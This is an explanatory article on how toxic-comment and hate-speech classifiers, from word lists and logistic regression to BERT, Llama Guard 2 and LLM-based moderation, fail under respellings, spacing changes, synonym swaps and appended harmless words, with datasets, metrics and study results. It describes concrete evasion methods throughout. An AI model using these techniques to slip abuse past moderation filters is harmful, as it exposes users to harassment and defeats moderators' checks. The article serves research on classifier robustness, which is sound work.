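# Adversarial robustness of toxic-comment classifiers, from traditional models to transformers

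## What toxicity classifiers are and how their robustness is measured

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores or labels written comments for abusive content such as insults, threats and hate. Online platforms use these programs because people post far more comments than moderators can read. People who want their abuse to stay up have a reason to change its spelling or wording until the classifier misses it. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still flags abusive comments after such changes. Researchers have measured it for simple models that count words and for large language models, and their results differ considerably, partly because they tested different classifiers in different ways.

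Platforms use toxicity scores in different ways. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns a score for each comment, and its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists three uses for it: giving feedback to the writer, sorting comments for moderators, and letting readers set their own filters. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a typical arrangement in Talk, a comment system. If a comment scores above the default threshold of 0.8, Talk warns the writer and offers a chance to rephrase. The revised comment appears immediately unless it still scores above the threshold, in which case it waits for a moderator. Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a module that scores every new post and chat message and can automatically flag those with high scores. Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective's models, advised against fully automated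 moderation because the models make too many errors.

### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech are different labels, and a classifier learns whichever one its training data use. Perspective API defines toxicity by its effect on other people, calling a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that will probably make somebody leave the conversation. Offensive language depends more on wording. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) counts a post as offensive if it contains any profanity, or an insult or threat against someone, whether open or veiled. Hate speech depends on the target. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) reserves the term for language that expresses hatred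 towards a group or is intended to humiliate or insult its members.

So "the damn printer is broken again" is offensive under the second definition, but it cannot be hate speech and would drive few people out of a conversation. A calmly worded post saying that a minority has no right to live in the country is hate speech even if it contains no rude words.

Classifiers often mistake offensive text for hate speech. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested five binary hate-speech classifiers on tweets that human raters had judged offensive but not hateful. Four of the five labeled between 60% and 77% of these tweets as hate. The fifth labeled only 11% as hate, but only because it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text, and on average over 40% of the words in a sentence were missing from its vocabulary.

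People don't agree on the labels either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment, and members of groups historically at risk of it, were more likely to call a random comment toxic. The "correct" answer in a robustness test is therefore usually a majority vote among a few paid raters. Detectors for all three labels work the same way and face the same evasion, so "toxicity classifier" can refer to any of them.

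### The families of classifier

The oldest kind of toxicity classifier is the **word list**, which flags any comment containing a listed term. Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a public lexicon of hate speech, and paid people to label them. Raters judged only 5% of the tweets to be hate speech and another 76% to be offensive, so the list is much more precise as a detector of offensive language than of hate speech. Some of its terms, such as "bird", are usually innocent.

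**Logistic regression** replaces the yes-or-no list with weights. The program counts features in the comment, multiplies each count $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ that it has learned from labelled examples, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

A linear support vector machine uses the same kind of weighted sum, but fits the weights to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. The features may be words, short sequences of words, or character n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring characters. For example, "idiot" contains the 3-grams "idi", "dio" and "iot". In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) found that logistic regression separated personal attacks from other Wikipedia comments better with character n-grams than with words. They suspected this was because expletives are spelled in many ways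 online. Word lists and these counting methods are the traditional models.

**Recurrent and convolutional networks** were the usual choice from about 2014 to 2018. Both turn each word or character into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar words near one another. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM or GRU, reads the vectors in order and updates a summary of the text as it goes. A convolutional network (CNN) slides a small window along the text to detect informative combinations of words or characters. In principle, both can use word order, which a bag of counts mostly discards. The gain on ordinary text is uneven. Zampieri and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a support vector machine on tweets, and the network found 63% of the offensive ones while the support vector machine found 43%. However, Gröndahl and colleagues retrained two character-based traditional-style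 models and two neural networks on four datasets and found that they performed similarly on most, with the character models slightly ahead on one.

**Transformers** represent each piece of a text in the context of all the others. Developers pretrain them on large general corpora, then fine-tune them on labelled comments. Most robustness studies test BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT splits its input into subword tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and this splitting causes some of its characteristic failures. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) found in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* that BERT flagged 91% of the toxic comments in an unaltered Wikipedia test set, against 82% for logistic regression. BERT's advantage was much smaller on a measure that also counts false alarms, 0.685 to 0.652. The commercial service Perspective API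 also uses a transformer, a multilingual model named Charformer, according to its *Research* page.

**Large language models** are transformers that can follow written instructions, so an operator can skip the fine-tuning. The operator writes a policy describing what the community forbids, sends it to the model with the comment, and asks whether the comment violates it. To change the rules, the operator edits the policy instead of collecting thousands of new labels. Perspective API will close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and some of its users have switched to this approach. In the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, one participant reported that their customers use a language-model triage tool that does the same job and adapts to each community.

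### The datasets behind most results

Four English-language collections supply the comments for most robustness experiments.

| Dataset | Source of the comments | Size | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw 2018 | Wikipedia talk pages | 159,571 training, 63,978 test | 9.5% toxic |
| Jigsaw 2019 | About 50 news sites, 2015–2017 | 1,804,875 | 8.0% toxic |
| Davidson et al. | Twitter | 24,802 | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive |
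| OLID | Twitter | 13,240 training, 860 test | 33% offensive |

Jigsaw published the two large sets for public competitions. For the 2018 set, it asked about 5,000 crowd-workers to rate comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their work. The labels record the majority's view, with separate labels for threats, insults, obscenity and attacks on identity, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, which also gives the sizes above. The share of toxic comments comes from Kurita and colleagues. The 2019 set comes from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that shut down in 2017 and left its archive open for research, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and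 "not toxic".

OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, is widely used because of the OffensEval contest, for which about 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*). The dataset is still in use. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025), for example, applies a transformer to it. The test set has only 860 tweets, 240 of them offensive, so a change of one percentage point in the share of offensive tweets detected represents only two or three tweets.

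None of the Twitter datasets is a representative sample of tweets. Davidson and colleagues took only tweets that contained a term from the lexicon. OLID was collected by searching for phrases and political keywords that tend to attract abuse, with the aim of making roughly 30% of the tweets offensive. Wikipedia comment datasets are enriched in a similar way. When Wulczyn and colleagues labelled a random sample of talk-page comments, 0.9% were personal attacks. Among comments that users wrote around the time they were blocked for such attacks, the share was 16.9%. Researchers need the extra examples to train a classifier, but the enrichment inflates some of the scores.

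Results on one dataset may not hold on another. Gröndahl and colleagues tested models on four datasets, including Davidson's tweets and the Wikipedia personal attacks. The models' average F1 score (a measure between 0 and 1, defined below) was between 0.70 and 0.86 on test data from the dataset they were trained on. On the other datasets it was never above 0.51, even though the text had not been altered to evade detection.

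### Kinds of alteration

**Obfuscation** changes how a word is written but keeps it readable, using a typo, a digit or look-alike character in place of a letter, a space inside a word, or a missing space between two words. For example, "idiot" becomes "id1ot". **Word substitution** uses a word of similar meaning, such as "simpleton" for "idiot". **Word appending** adds harmless words and leaves the abusive text unchanged. Surveys of the wider field often instead sort attacks by the unit of text that changes. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) distinguish character-level, word-level, sentence-level and mixed attacks.

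Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding hateful material to an ordinary comment makes it hateful, but a hateful comment stays hateful when friendly material is added. Appending works because a classifier that weighs the evidence for both classes against each other gets the second case wrong. In their experiments, Gröndahl and colleagues added 10 to 50 random words to each hateful text. Kurita and colleagues made the attack less conspicuous by repeating harmless parts of the comment at its end.

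Experimenters also have to keep the altered comment abusive and legible, or the classifier would be right to pass it. With obfuscation, they mostly assume that readers can still recognize the original word. Substitution is riskier, since a near-synonym may be milder than the original. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) recommend three limits for their attack, ToxicTrap: it may change at most 10% of the words, each replacement must be the same part of speech, and the old and new sentences must score as close in meaning on a separate language model. These checks are automatic, and a similarity score is weaker evidence than a human reader's opinion.

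### What the attacker can find out

An attacker has the most knowledge in a white-box attack, with access to the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which change to the text would lower the score fastest. An attacker without the internals may still be able to submit comments and see their exact scores, which show whether each change helped. An attacker with less access sees only whether the comment appeared. Some attackers get no response from the classifier and must rely on general knowledge, such as which words filters usually catch.

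The literature's other common term, "black box", covers any attacker who can't see the classifier's internals, so two black-box studies may assume attackers with very different access. ToxicTrap uses the classifier's scores. It replaces each word of a comment with a placeholder and ranks the words by how much the score changes. It then tries replacements in that order until the classifier's label changes or the attack reaches its limits. An attack that uses the classifier's responses to guide its search in this way is called an adaptive attack.

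Kurita and colleagues object that ordinary users would rarely see a classifier's weights or scores, and would have only public labelled data and weak hints from which comments get flagged. They therefore trained a simple model on Jigsaw 2019, took the 50,000 words it associated most strongly with toxicity, and altered those words wherever they occurred in the test comments, without using the classifiers under test. Every classifier thus faces comments changed by the same fixed rule. A third design builds altered comments against one classifier and tries them on another. If the second classifier also misclassifies them, the attack transfers.

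Which design is more realistic depends on the platform. The objection is fair for a site that keeps its model private, but weaker for one that relies on a scoring service outsiders can also query, since an attacker could test comments on the same model beforehand. Even under the Talk arrangement, the writer learns from the warning that the first version scored too high, before any moderator has seen it. In general, a fixed alteration shows what a casual evader could achieve, while an adaptive attack comes closer to showing what a patient one could. Neither gives an upper limit on the damage, because a cleverer rule or a longer search may do better.

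### Precision, recall and attack success rate

Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold $t$: the program flags a comment when its score is above $t$. Let $TP$ be the number of toxic comments that the classifier flags, $FN$ the number of toxic comments that it misses, and $FP$ the number of harmless comments that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

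Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Some papers report F1 for the toxic class alone, while others average the F1 scores of both classes ("macro-averaged" F1), which usually gives a higher number because harmless comments are easier to recognise. The convolutional network that Zampieri and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.70 for the toxic class and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.80.

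Raising the threshold generally trades recall for precision. Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425, where precision and recall were both 0.63 and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. Among 100,000 random Wikipedia comments containing 900 attacks, it would catch about 567 attacks and wrongly flag about 337 harmless comments. If the same error rates held in an enriched collection where 11.7% of comments are attacks, precision would rise to about 96% with no improvement in the classifier, while recall would stay at 63%. Robustness studies rely on recall partly because enrichment inflates precision in this way.

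Some authors avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Borkan and colleagues favour threshold-free measures because the choice of threshold can drastically change results. But a platform that hides comments automatically has to choose a threshold, and an attacker evades the filter by getting a toxic comment to score below it.

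Adaptive studies usually report something else:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{attacked comments that the classifier passes after the change}}{\text{all attacked comments}}$$

Bespalov and colleagues attack only comments that the classifier already correctly identifies as toxic. This is normal practice, because a toxic comment that already passes doesn't need to be disguised.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 toxic comments and a classifier flags 900 of them. Its recall is 90%. An attacker alters all 900, and 630 then pass. The attack success rate is 630/900, or 70%. The classifier still flags 270 of the original 1,000, so its recall has fallen to 27%. As long as the attacker leaves the other 100 comments alone, the two measures are linked by

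$$\text{recall after}=\text{recall before}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

and here 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. The drop is 63 percentage points, or 70% of the starting value, and papers use both ways of putting it. Kurita and colleagues, for instance, give the relative change. They also altered toxic comments that the classifier had missed at the start. If some of those get flagged after the change, they offset part of the loss, and the relative fall in recall then comes out smaller than the attack success rate.

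Converting between attack success rate and recall under attack requires the clean score, which is the recall on unaltered text. If one paper reports an attack success rate of 70% and another reports a recall of 27% under attack, the results are the same if the second classifier had a clean recall of 90%. If its clean recall was only 50%, the attack success rate was 46%, and it resisted the attack better than the first classifier. Clean scores do vary this much. The BERT model of Kurita and colleagues had a clean recall of 91% on Jigsaw 2018 and 72% on OLID, and the support vector machine of Zampieri and colleagues had 43% on OLID. An attack that succeeded 70% of the time would reduce these recalls to 27%, 22% and 13%.

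Comparing classifiers by their recall on the same comments before and after alteration can still mislead if their thresholds differ. A classifier that flags every comment has a recall of 100% and an attack success rate of zero, but no platform could use it. Two classifiers are comparable under attack only if they also wrongly flag about the same share of harmless comments.

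## Why different architectures react differently to altered text

Every classifier first turns a comment into numbers, using whole words, runs of characters, fragments of words or single bytes as its units. An alteration helps an evader if it changes those numbers a lot while a human reader hardly notices. Because the units differ, the same respelling can remove all the evidence of toxicity from one classifier's numbers but only part of it from another's.

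### Words with weights

A word list flags "idiot" wherever it occurs, so adding friendly text around the word has no effect, but the list misses "idi0t" unless somebody has entered that spelling. Logistic regression on words also misses the new spelling, and adding friendly text lowers the toxicity score it gives the comment.

Take an invented model with a constant of −2 and weights of +0.2 for "you" and +3 for "idiot". For the comment "you idiot" it gives

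$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2+0.2+3)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.2}}\approx 0.77$$

If the writer types "idi0t", a string that never occurred in training, the model has no weight for it. The sum falls to −1.8 and the score to 0.14. If the writer keeps the original insult and appends "love", which has a weight of −1.5, the sum is −0.3 and the score is 0.43. Both versions pass at a threshold of 0.5, but only the respelled one passes at 0.4.

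Respelling a word can remove only what that word contributed, so further typos in "idi0t" have no effect. Appending words has no such limit, because each "love" subtracts another 1.5. "Idiot" still contributes +3, but two additions of "love" bring the score down to the same 0.14. Because added words don't affect the result of a word list, Gröndahl and colleagues suggest reconsidering keyword methods.

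Replacing an insult with a synonym may or may not evade the classifier. The model learns a separate weight for each word and has no information that "simpleton" is related to "idiot". If "simpleton" appeared often in abusive training comments, it has a high weight of its own. If it appeared in none, the swap works as well as a typo.

### Runs of characters

Logistic regression on character n-grams computes the same kind of sum, but spreads the evidence for an insult over many overlapping features. "Idiot" contains 15 runs of one to five characters, counting the two "i"s separately. Changing the "o" to a zero removes the 8 runs that include it and leaves 7: "i", "d", "i", "t", "id", "di" and "idi".

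The 7 surviving letter runs carry less than half of the evidence. Single letters occur in nearly every comment, and "idi" also occurs in "idiom" and "liquidity". Only the long runs point clearly to the insult, and a single change is most likely to alter those. The effect also depends on which letter changes, since a new first letter would leave 10 runs intact and a new middle letter only 6.

Removing spaces changes what a character model sees, even though every letter stays in order, because the model counts the space as a character. Of the 35 character runs in "you idiot", 14 include the space. Joining the words deletes all 14 and creates 9 new ones across the join, such as "uid". The lost runs marked where words begin and end, which can help the model distinguish the insult "twit", followed by a space, from "twitt", which is probably the start of "Twitter". Gröndahl and colleagues suspect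 that this is why removing spaces hurt their character models while inserting extra ones did not.

### Words outside the vocabulary

The recurrent and convolutional networks in the same experiments look up each word's vector in a fixed vocabulary. All words outside the vocabulary share one vector, that of the unknown-word token, so the networks receive the same input for "idi0t", a rare surname and a mistyped "weather".

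A space inside a word usually produces two placeholders instead of one. Removing every space does more damage, because the network then treats the whole comment as one unknown word. "You idiot" and "have a nice day" each become the same placeholder when their spaces are removed, so they receive the same score. Whether abuse goes undetected depends on what the placeholder happened to appear with in training. Gröndahl and colleagues removed this dependence on chance by adding the word "love" after the joined text, which left the network with one uninformative token and one friendly word.

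Some networks avoid the placeholder by building a vector for an unknown word from the character sequences it contains. Kurita and colleagues used one such method, fastText, in one of their classifiers. They point out that swapping two letters still causes difficulty because it changes different sequences in every word, so the vectors shift in unrelated directions and the network has no consistent pattern to learn.

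### Fragments of words

BERT's tokenizer splits a word missing from its vocabulary into fragments instead of replacing it with a placeholder. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what is left. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) shows "boston" as one token and the misspelled "bosfon" as three, "bo", "sf" and "on". With the misspelling, BERT no longer uses what it learned about the token "boston" in pretraining.

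A respelled insult causes trouble because its fragments form an unfamiliar sequence, not because the tokenizer splits it. According to *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), the tokenizer cuts even the correctly spelled "moron" into "mo" and "ron". During fine-tuning, however, BERT repeatedly receives these two fragments together with a toxic label.

*HABERTOR* (2020), which describes a BERT-based hate-speech detector, compares the fragments to character n-grams chosen for their frequency and expects them to help with deliberate misspellings. The fragments do preserve more of a misspelled word than a placeholder would. But n-grams overlap, so changing one letter leaves some of them intact, whereas each letter belongs to only one fragment, and changing it can also shift the boundaries of the fragments that follow. When *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gave BERT n-grams instead during fine-tuning,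 results got worse, presumably because BERT had been pretrained on different units.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect of this re-splitting. At equal corruption rates, random character changes disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times more than deleting whole words. Nine models that turn sentences into vectors kept roughly $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ of their original quality, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of characters or words corrupted. The decay rate $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 for deleted words and between 5.68 and 8.70 for changed characters. With 10% corruption, the models therefore kept about 86% of their quality after word deletions and 42–57% after character changes. Part of that gap arises because changing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. The wide spread between models under character changes is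 harder to explain this way, and Tao and colleagues attribute it to the models' different tokenizers.

In the same study, architecture did not explain all the differences in robustness. Eight pretrained transformers reacted very differently to deleted words, with decay rates from 2.1 to 9.7. After identical further training on matching sentence pairs, all eight had rates between 1.41 and 1.57. The training only partly narrowed the differences for character changes. So two classifiers with the same design can differ in robustness because of what their developers trained them to do.

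Evaders also choose which words to misspell. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested BERT on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A single typo in a random word lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%. Accuracy fell to 69.0% when the typo was in the word that most influenced the answer, but only to 91.7% when it was in the least influential word. Many comments are toxic because of a single insult, and the writer knows which word that is.

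### What context can restore

A transformer can repair some of this damage because it also uses the surrounding text to represent each fragment. In an example from Kurita and colleagues, a classifier needs the other words to tell whether "duck" means a bird, as in a sentence about swimming, or is a disguised swear word, as in a crude phrase.

BERT can usually tell from the surrounding words which of several similar words belongs in a sentence. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) collected about 2.6 million sentences containing a word that could become indistinguishable from another if its inner letters were scrambled, such as "form" and "from". When they hid that word, BERT gave the correct candidate the highest probability 97% of the time. This is close to a best case, since the rest of each sentence was intact and BERT only had to rank a short list. A comment with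 five respelled words would give it much less context.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of splitting a word from the effect of misspelling it. They cut correctly spelled words into arbitrary pieces and checked whether the internal representation of the last piece in Llama2-7B, a large language model, matched the whole word. At the best layer, it matched for more than 80% of words. When they instead swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the figure was about 40%. This suggests that large language models handle unusual splits much better than misspellings.

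A match of this kind shows that the model contains the information but not whether it uses it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave models questions split into single characters, then subtracted the part of the internal state that corresponded to each rebuilt word. Accuracy dropped substantially when they began subtracting in the early layers, so the models depended on the rebuilt words. The ability to handle split text varies greatly between models. On easy science questions, splitting the text into characters lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and by 35.8 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

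Larger models also handle altered text better than smaller ones in the same family. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition, using only definitions that each model could solve unaltered. With one stray character in the most important word of the definition, the smallest Gemma 2 model still got 86% right and the largest 95%. These models are all far bigger than the BERT classifiers in most toxicity studies, so the results are more relevant to a moderation system built on a large language model than to a fine-tuned BERT.

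### Synonyms and added words

Replacing "idiot" with "simpleton" poses a different problem from misspelling it as "idi0t". The new word is spelled correctly and the tokenizer handles it normally, so detection depends on whether the classifier has learned that the word is an insult. Pretraining helps because words that occur in similar contexts get similar representations, so a transformer may flag a synonym that was rare in its labelled data. But the model still has to learn to separate insults from milder words during fine-tuning, and it misclassifies some synonyms.

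Bespalov and colleagues' ToxicTrap attack exploits this similarity by replacing a word with one of its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, or with a word that BERT predicts for the gap. Its character changes, by contrast, are meant to produce a string that the detector doesn't recognise but a reader can easily correct.

The effect of added words depends largely on how a network combines the signals from each position into one score. Averaging them weakens the toxic signal as harmless words accumulate, while taking the maximum keeps the strongest signal however long the comment gets. The recurrent classifiers of Kurita and colleagues use both, plus a learned weighting. In their tests, BERT withstood added text better than respelling. They suggest that its reliance on attention may be why, but leave the question open.

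### Models that take characters or bytes

Transformers can also work without a vocabulary of word fragments. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes three examples. ByT5 processes the bytes that encode the text, CANINE processes characters and then shortens the sequence, and the Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches of varying length. In ByT5's input, "idiot" and "idi0t" differ in one of five bytes. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the fragility of fragments as one reason for such designs and cites Perspective API's Charformer as an example.

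Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) provide the best-controlled evidence in *TokSuite*. They trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizer, then asked them simple questions containing typos, look-alike letters and other everyday changes. The byte-level model was substantially more robust than the models that used standard word fragments, even though it was trained on far less text (about 100 gigabytes, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer). A model with an unusual tokenizer called TokenMonster also did well, so models that use fragments can be robust too. All 14 models struggled with decorative Unicode characters.

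Bytes don't encode what characters look like. The Cyrillic "о" takes two bytes and the Latin "o" takes one, so a model has to learn from examples that people use them interchangeably. Kurita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ELMo, an older network that builds its word vectors from characters. ELMo lost 36% of its recall under their alterations, compared with 33% for a character-based model they had trained to undo respellings. This small gap is consistent with their view that character input helps most after training on altered text.

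### Looking for the failure inside BERT and RoBERTa

The explanations above predict failures from the form of the input. Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for failures inside trained classifiers in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025, since revised). They examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much information each token takes from the others. They used versions of BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) with 144 heads each.

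They fine-tuned both models on Jigsaw's 2019 comments and, separately, on ToxiGen, a collection of statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups. They then ran a white-box word-substitution attack on 7,400 toxic and harmless texts per classifier and kept the texts whose label flipped. In one case, replacing "observations" with "terms" made a classifier label a sentence harmless even though it still contained "imbeciles". Finally, they set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and recorded how many of the flipped texts the classifier then labeled correctly.

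| Classifier | Attacks that succeeded | Flipped texts correct with the top head off | Same test on a held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 67.9% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 32.6% | 70.6% | 71.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | 23.6% | 24.0% |

Before the intervention, all four classifiers got almost none of these texts right, but only because the set consists of successful attacks. For the last column, Furniturewala and Zubiaga chose the head on a random half of the texts and tested it on the other half. The results agree within one percentage point, so the choice of head was not due to chance. But both halves come from the same attack, so the check doesn't show that the head matters for other attacks. Switching off five heads raised accuracy on the Jigsaw texts to about 85% for BERT and 77% for RoBERTa, and on the ToxiGen texts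 to between 34% and 39%.

Turning two heads off lowered accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments, 7.9% of which were toxic, by 0.2 points for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga raised the toxic share to 50%, the losses grew to 9.6 and 19.5 points, and at 90% they reached 18.6 and 36.9 points. They conclude that on Jigsaw these heads specialise in detecting toxicity. The top head in each Jigsaw classifier was also the one that mattered most for classifying unaltered comments.

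Their figures allow a further step. Accuracy on a mixed set is a weighted average of accuracy on its two parts, so if a fraction $r$ of the texts is toxic, the change from switching off the heads is

$$\Delta(r)=r\,\Delta_{\text{toxic}}+(1-r)\,\Delta_{\text{harmless}}$$

This is a straight line, and the five mixtures they tested do lie close to one. Extending it to 0% and 100% toxic gives approximate effects for each kind of text, in percentage points:

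| Classifier, two heads off | Toxic texts that had evaded it | Harmless texts it had wrongly flagged after the attack | Unaltered toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0 | +74 | −21 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0 | +97 | −41 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +14 | +34 | −2 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +40 | +26 | +2 |

On Jigsaw, the intervention recovered almost none of the toxic comments that had evaded the classifier. Nearly all the gain came from harmless comments that the attack had caused the classifier to flag. At least 88% of the 5,026 texts whose predictions flipped for BERT were harmless, because only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic. A platform worried about evasion would gain almost nothing and lose 21 or 41 points of recall on undisguised abuse. The ToxiGen results are more encouraging, with real recoveries and little loss of recall.

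The mixture also complicates a fairness finding by Furniturewala and Zubiaga, who report that recovery on Jigsaw differed by the group a comment mentioned. With BERT, for example, recovery was 49.7 points for comments about Black people and 57.5 for comments about white people. If the share of toxic comments differs between groups, that alone could produce such gaps.

Switching off an attention head can show that its output affects the classifier's answers, but not that the weakness is in that head. Any change that makes a classifier flag fewer comments can correct false alarms, so raising the threshold might have the same effect. A useful control would be to raise the threshold until recall on unaltered comments fell as much as it did with the head switched off, then compare how many false alarms each change corrected.

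In their study of typos, Tsuji and colleagues switched off the attention heads in the largest Gemma 2 model that reacted most distinctively to typos, and accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 95% to 67%. As a control, they switched off the same number of random heads, which lowered accuracy to 33%. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish components that repair typos from components that typos disrupt.

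Furniturewala and Zubiaga extended the work to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. On ToxiGen, switching off one head in an early layer raised accuracy on attacked texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. None of the ten heads most involved in the failures were among the ten most important for unaltered text. This would make suppression more attractive, but they did not measure how it affected accuracy on unaltered text. They tested the suppressed version of each classifier on texts altered to fool the original. An attacker with white-box access could calculate new substitutions against the suppressed version, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga report no test of this.

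## Experiments that apply the same alterations to several architectures

On unaltered text, old and new classifiers often score nearly the same. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compared 38 models and found an F1 of 90.9% for BERT and 89.6% for a support vector machine. *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (Bodapati, Gella and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT on Wikipedia comments with a simple classifier that averages word vectors. BERT had an F1 of 96.8% and the simple classifier had 95.6%. This F1 weights each class by its size, so it mostly reflects performance on harmless comments. Splitting the words into BERT's fragments first raised the simple classifier's score to 96.1%, so part of BERT's lead came from its tokenizer.

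When classifiers differ this little in accuracy, a difference in robustness could matter more to a platform. To measure that difference, researchers have to give every classifier the same altered comments. Most studies that did this for toxicity date from 2018 to 2022.

### Character runs against whole words

In 2018 Gröndahl and colleagues tried six alterations on seven classifiers. Two obfuscate words, either by swapping two inner letters or by replacing letters with digits. Two change the spacing, either by adding a space inside each content word or by removing all spaces. The last two append 10 to 50 words, taken either from a list of common English words or from the harmless part of the training data. The researchers altered only the hateful test comments and reported F1 for the hate class. The table shows five of the seven classifiers.

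| Classifier | Data | Unaltered | Typos | Digits | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added | Harmless-class words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Logistic regression, words | Tweets (Davidson et al.) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| LSTM | Racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
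| CNN+GRU | Racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU | Tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The two classifiers missing from the table fit the same pattern. A small neural network that used short character sequences behaved almost exactly like the character-based logistic regression. The other classifier was a third CNN+GRU, a convolutional network that feeds into a recurrent one. It scored only 0.43 on unaltered text and fell to 0.04 or lower under five of the six alterations.

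Removing the spaces took the character model from 0.75 to 0.54 and every word-based model to about zero. The character model's loss is larger than it looks, because F1 falls more slowly than recall here. The harmless comments stayed as they were, so the number of false alarms did not change. If $R$ is recall and $f$ is the number of false alarms per hateful comment, then

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{R+1+f}$$

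If precision and recall both started at 0.75, $f$ is 0.25, and an F1 of 0.54 corresponds to a recall of about 0.46. The classifier would have lost 38% of its recall, although its F1 fell by only 28%.

The comparison is seriously confounded because both character models were trained and tested on Wikipedia comments, while every word-based model was trained and tested on tweets. The average Wikipedia comment in the collection has 84 words and the average tweet has 20, so adding 30 words more than doubles the length of an average tweet but lengthens an average Wikipedia comment by about a third. A longer comment also has more places where evidence useful to the classifier can survive an attack.

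The two CNN+GRU classifiers in the table have the same architecture, but their robustness differs widely because of their training data alone. Extra spaces left one at 0.43 and the other at 0.08, and common words left them at 0.64 and 0.18. The weaker classifier was trained on part of a collection of only 2,435 tweets and is the one that learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text. These differences are as large as many of those between architectures in the table.

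Gröndahl and colleagues retrained the character models on tweets and the neural networks on Wikipedia comments to compare their accuracy on unaltered text, but they ran the attacks only on the original pairings of model and training data. They could have removed the confound between the two by attacking the retrained models as well.

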